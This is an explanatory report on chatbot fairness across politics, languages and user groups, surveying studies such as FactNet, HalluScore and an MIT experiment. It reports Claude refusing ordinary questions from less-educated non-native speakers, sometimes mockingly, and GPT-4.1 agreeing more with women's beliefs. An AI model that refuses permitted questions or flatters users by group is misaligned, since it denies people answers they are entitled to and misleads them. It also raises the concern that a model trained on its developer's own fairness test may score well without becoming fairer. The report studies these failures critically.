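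Both encyclopedias were more often too kind to politicians than too harsh. The researchers used experts' ratings of parties to identify the politicians' ideologies. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to supporters of gay rights, while Wikipedia was somewhat more favourable to supporters of gay rights and immigration. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

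The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. But when the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. A more serious gap is that nobody compared the judges' ratings with people's or checked whether the articles were accurate. Accuracy matters because a favourable article about a politician who governed well may be correct.

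Researchers can make model judges more trustworthy by testing them too. Abboud and colleagues found that their main conclusions held up after they had a second model rescore every pair, hid the countries' names from both judges in some cases, and asked two people to grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

### Developers that test their own chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a test, ran it on their own models and used one of their own models to grade the answers. OpenAI also wrote the examples of good answers. Its grader didn't give even those a perfect score, so the standard is at least strict. In Anthropic's test, two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Claude, which is some evidence that the grader wasn't simply favouring Anthropic's models.

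The larger risk is that a company trains a chatbot to do well on its own definition of fairness. Anthropic uses even-handedness to train and test Claude, so a rising score could mean that Claude has become fairer, or only that it has become better at writing matching essays. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on a group of tests that included bias. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for political even-handedness, and ran most of that model's evaluations in-house.

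Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so Harris and colleagues could reuse the prompts, and Amayuelas and colleagues could adapt the grading method to 16 languages. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimate for everyday ChatGPT use this way, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

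## Whether languages and groups of users are served equally well

Most tests of chatbots use English questions and give the model no information about who is asking. Their results may not hold for a shopkeeper who asks in Chichewa about Malawi's tax cut, or for someone with little schooling who asks in halting English. For example, chatbots gave American voters complete answers less often in Spanish than in English, and they describe some governments more favorably in the country's own language.

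### How uneven data becomes uneven service

If few people have written in a language or about a place, a model has less text to learn from in pretraining and picks up fewer facts. Developers also have fewer example replies, raters and tests in that language, so post-training may fix fewer faults. Searching the web helps less because a page that answers the question may not exist.

Wikipedia covers much more in some languages than in others. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matched facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database, with passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles supplied 84.3% of the matching passages, while the 151 with fewer than 10,000 supplied 2.9%. Even when one of these small Wikipedias had a page on the right subject, the software found a given fact there 36% of the time, compared with 79% in the large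 ones. The software missed more in small languages, but many of the pages are also very short.

Coverage of places is just as uneven. Of the subjects in the collection that have a location, 52% are in Europe or North America and 5% are in sub-Saharan Africa.

A model can partly make up for a lack of text in one language by learning from text in another. If its training text explains photosynthesis in English and it can write Yoruba, it can explain photosynthesis in Yoruba. But if hardly anyone has written about a Malawian town in any language, a model will have little information about it to give in any language. A user can therefore get a poor answer because of the language of the question or because of its subject, and many tests don't separate these two causes.

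### Facts that few people have written down

Shen and colleagues also tested two models on 2,000 of their facts, without search. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong.

| Model | Languages with 100,000 or more articles | 10,000 to 100,000 articles | Fewer than 10,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

The models declined to answer only about 3% of the time, so they mostly guessed when they didn't know. They did worst on dates. In the best-documented group, GPT-4o got 34.2% of questions about dates and periods wrong, but only 12.8% of those about locations.

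The researchers seem to have asked every question in English, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" If so, the groups in these figures reflect where people have documented a fact, not which language the user writes in, and an English speaker who asks about a minor Malawian politician faces the same errors as a Chichewa speaker. Both models are now old, and current ones recall far more, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that models do worst on facts that little has been written about.

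### False answers in Arabic

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic, again without search, and had people label the answers. Some were trick questions, such as when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule. The labelers counted an answer as a factual hallucination if it confidently stated something false, but not if it was "I don't know."

GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 25.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 33.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35.8%. OpenAI's o3 reached 80.1%, and two models built for Arabic, Jais and Noon, reached 80.4% and 85.0%.

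These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The team began with 1,153 sound questions and kept only the 327 that had fooled at least three of the 17 models. It then wrote 500 more to exploit the weaknesses it had noticed. The test has no English version, so it can't show that the models do worse in Arabic than in English.

Sixteen of the 17 models did worse on questions about Arab culture than on the test as a whole. GPT-5's rate was 25.2% overall and 33.4% on these questions, Claude Opus 4's rose from 33.0% to 45.5%, and Grok 4's from 65.4% to 79.2%. The whole test was in one language, so the subject probably explains the difference.

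The results are also evidence against the idea that each language needs its own model. The four Arabic models did much worse than the best general ones, with rates between 68.7% and 85.0%. But they all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small, so a large model built for Arabic might do much better.

The test leaves out everyday speech. When a question was partly in a regional dialect, the team rewrote it in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Many people type to a chatbot roughly as they talk, so a model that does well in the formal language may still misread their messages.

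### What newer models do

The best models now score almost as well on translated exams as they do in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's score on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam, as a percentage of the model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.6% in Arabic, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6%, 94.0% and 87.0%.

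An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which tested older models on a different translation of the exam, reported Yoruba scores that ranged from 46.1% to 78.9% of the English scores. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% on one test in English and 42.7% on its Amharic translation.

Reporting scores in other languages as percentages of the English score makes the remaining gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English. If its Yoruba score is 87.0% of its English score, it answers 78.3% correctly in Yoruba, and its errors more than double, from 10 in 100 to about 22. If the score were 98.5% of the English one, errors would rise only to about 11 in 100.

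A translated exam has the same chemistry and history questions in every language. The results therefore show that Fable 5.2 can use in Yoruba what it learned in English, but not that it knows much about the places where people speak Yoruba. The table has no figure for Chichewa. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest reasoning setting, and most everyday answers get less reasoning effort.

Even a model that knows the same facts in two languages may present them differently. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) sampled 309,815 conversations involving subjective tasks in 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each reply. The study controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values, and found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it praised people's ideas and work more. It was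 most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

Two people with the same business plan, one writing in Hindi and the other in Russian, could therefore come away with different ideas of how good it is. Some of the difference may be ordinary politeness, since conversational customs differ. But if the plan has a serious flaw, the Hindi speaker needs to hear about it as much as the Russian speaker does. Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, which would make the difference an example of weaker post-training.

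### Fifteen countries compared

Exams and trick questions don't closely resemble what citizens ask chatbots. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots described 30 topics, two for each of 15 countries. During 2025, the researchers questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok in English and in local languages. One group of experts wrote a reference text on each topic, and a second group scored the chatbots' descriptions from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, neutrality, balance and tone.

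The United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.1 overall, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico averaged 3.88 or less. Rich countries didn't always score higher. Brazil and Egypt had the highest scores for accuracy, 4.38, while France tied with India for the second-lowest score for balance, 3.50, above only Peru's 3.38.

Egypt's result shows that how well a country's problems are documented matters more than how wealthy the country is. Several chatbots gave detailed accounts of how Egyptian police use morality laws and online entrapment against gay people, which human rights groups and foreign reporters have covered for decades. On West Papua, where Indonesia faces a long-running independence conflict, chatbots tended to write about "long-standing tensions" and left out much of what local and specialist reporters have alleged about the security forces. On Romania, they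 described the structure of the health system well but mostly omitted the hospital fires and corruption cases that Romanians argue about.

The gap between countries is only about half a point, and it may partly reflect the study's design. Each country had its own topics, and a harder topic or a stricter group of graders could lower a country's score. Britain's topics included the National Health Service, which is easier to describe fairly than a separatist conflict. The gap between chatbots was larger, at almost a full point, with Grok averaging 4.59 and Meta AI 3.63, so for someone in Indonesia asking about their own country, switching chatbots could more than make up for the country's lower score.

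### The same question under a different name

Two people using the same language can also get different answers. The simplest way to check is to keep the question fixed and change only what the model knows about the user. Eloundou and colleagues replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different names and had a language model compare the replies. The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, from writing a CV to debugging code.

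The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of replies to users with men's and women's names, or to users with Asian, Black, Hispanic and white names. To measure stereotypes, they counted pairs of replies that fit one, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Because replies vary at random, they then subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of English requests. The rate was highest for requests to write stories, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and stayed below 1% for the other models.

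The result for race is less certain, because the grading model's ratings matched human ratings less closely for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes. OpenAI also graded its own models, using private conversations that outsiders can't check.

A first name like "Melissa" reveals less about a writer, though, than a message full of dialect or grammatical mistakes does. In real life, people from different backgrounds also choose different topics and words. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect bias that arises from how people write.

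### Education, fluency and country

Stronger clues produced much larger differences in an experiment at MIT. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country. 1,000 questions came from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

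On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, the drop was less consistent, and GPT-4's wasn't statistically significant. Non-native speakers with little education got the worst answers. For highly educated users, country made little difference, except that Claude did worse for Iranians.

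Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 refused hardly any. In some refusals, Claude told users that the subject seemed outside their life experience and that it didn't want to mislead them, although it gave other users the right answer. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of Claude's replies imitated broken English.

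Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters may be partly responsible. A rater who knows little about a subject may reward an answer that confirms a mistaken belief, and the model may learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed.

Few users introduce themselves with a biography, and the ones used here were often caricatures written by another model. The imitation of broken English suggests that a model may sometimes have been playing the character instead of answering the person. The models are also more than two years old. But the set-up is less artificial than it was, because chatbots now commonly remember facts about their users.

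The two studies' results may differ largely because the studies used different clues about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the general point that a model that looks fair when researchers change a name may not look fair when they change something else.

More recent work suggests that outright refusals are becoming a less useful measure of equal service. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), two models gave all users the same access to answers, but the quality of the interaction differed by identity. The researchers point out that tone and expressed confidence can affect whether someone trusts and acts on advice, even when the facts are the same.

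Differences in how often a chatbot agrees with users can also affect the accuracy of its answers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of conversations with vulnerable users, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's. The paper calls the result exploratory because some groups were small. If the result is confirmed, GPT-4.1 would be less likely to correct a woman's mistaken belief about her health than a man's.

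### Why one kind of fairness can rule out another

Giving everyone the same answer isn't enough for a chatbot to serve groups of users equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean education or engineering, and the chatbot knows only each user's sex. Of the men, 80 want engineering projects and 20 want education projects. Of the women, 40 want engineering and 60 want education.

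| What the chatbot does | Men who get the wrong list | Women who get the wrong list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the engineering list | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Gives men engineering and women education | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Gives women education, and men engineering two times in three | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin for everyone | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Giving everyone the engineering list treats all users identically, but the list is wrong for women three times as often as for men. Adapting the answer to the user's sex produces the fewest mistakes, but it gives the wrong list to all 40 women who are engineers and the right one to all 80 men who are. This is the stereotype that Eloundou and colleagues worried about.

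A developer could insist on equal error rates and still adapt the answers. The third row shows this, but the rates become equal only by giving 20 more men the wrong list, without helping any women. The coin toss is the only way to treat everyone identically and give both groups the same error rate, and it is wrong half the time.

The chatbot can avoid this problem by asking which ECE the user means, or by giving both lists, because the user knows the missing information. Neither approach fixes the gap between English and Yoruba, where the model lacks skill or knowledge. A developer could equalise those error rates by making the English answers worse, but that wouldn't help Yoruba speakers. A difference in error rates is a useful warning sign, but the aim should be to improve the worse service.

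Adapting an answer to a user's request is also easier to defend than adapting it to a guess about their group. If a learner asks for plain English, the answer should use shorter sentences but give the same tax rate. Claude's refusals in the MIT experiment were wrong because they rested on a guess that some people couldn't use an answer.

### People who had nobody to ask

A chatbot that serves some users better than others may still be a great improvement for people who had no expert to ask. A Yoruba speaker with no doctor or accountant nearby has little reason to care that the chatbot is slightly better in English. Dragomir and colleagues found average scores near or above 4 out of 5 in most of the countries they studied, and they argue that free chatbots already offer a reasonably accurate account of elections, health services and rights where textbooks are old or the press isn't free.

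This is a strong argument for general explanations. Someone who learns how their country's courts work has gained something, even if a Canadian asking the same question would have got a more detailed answer. If well-served users gain more than everyone else, inequality can grow even as access widens, but that isn't a reason to deny anyone the smaller gain.

The argument is weaker when a person needs a particular fact and will act on it. A wrong deadline can be worse than no answer, because someone who gets no answer may keep looking. The British trials that found chatbots as informative as search engines didn't test cases like this.

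The argument also depends on poorer users getting an answer and on that answer being good. In the MIT experiment, Claude most often refused the less educated non-native speakers, who, according to the argument, had the most to gain. Fable 5.2 has nearly closed the gap in Yoruba on the translated exam but Haiku 5.5 has not, and people who can't afford an expert are also less likely to be able to pay for the largest model.
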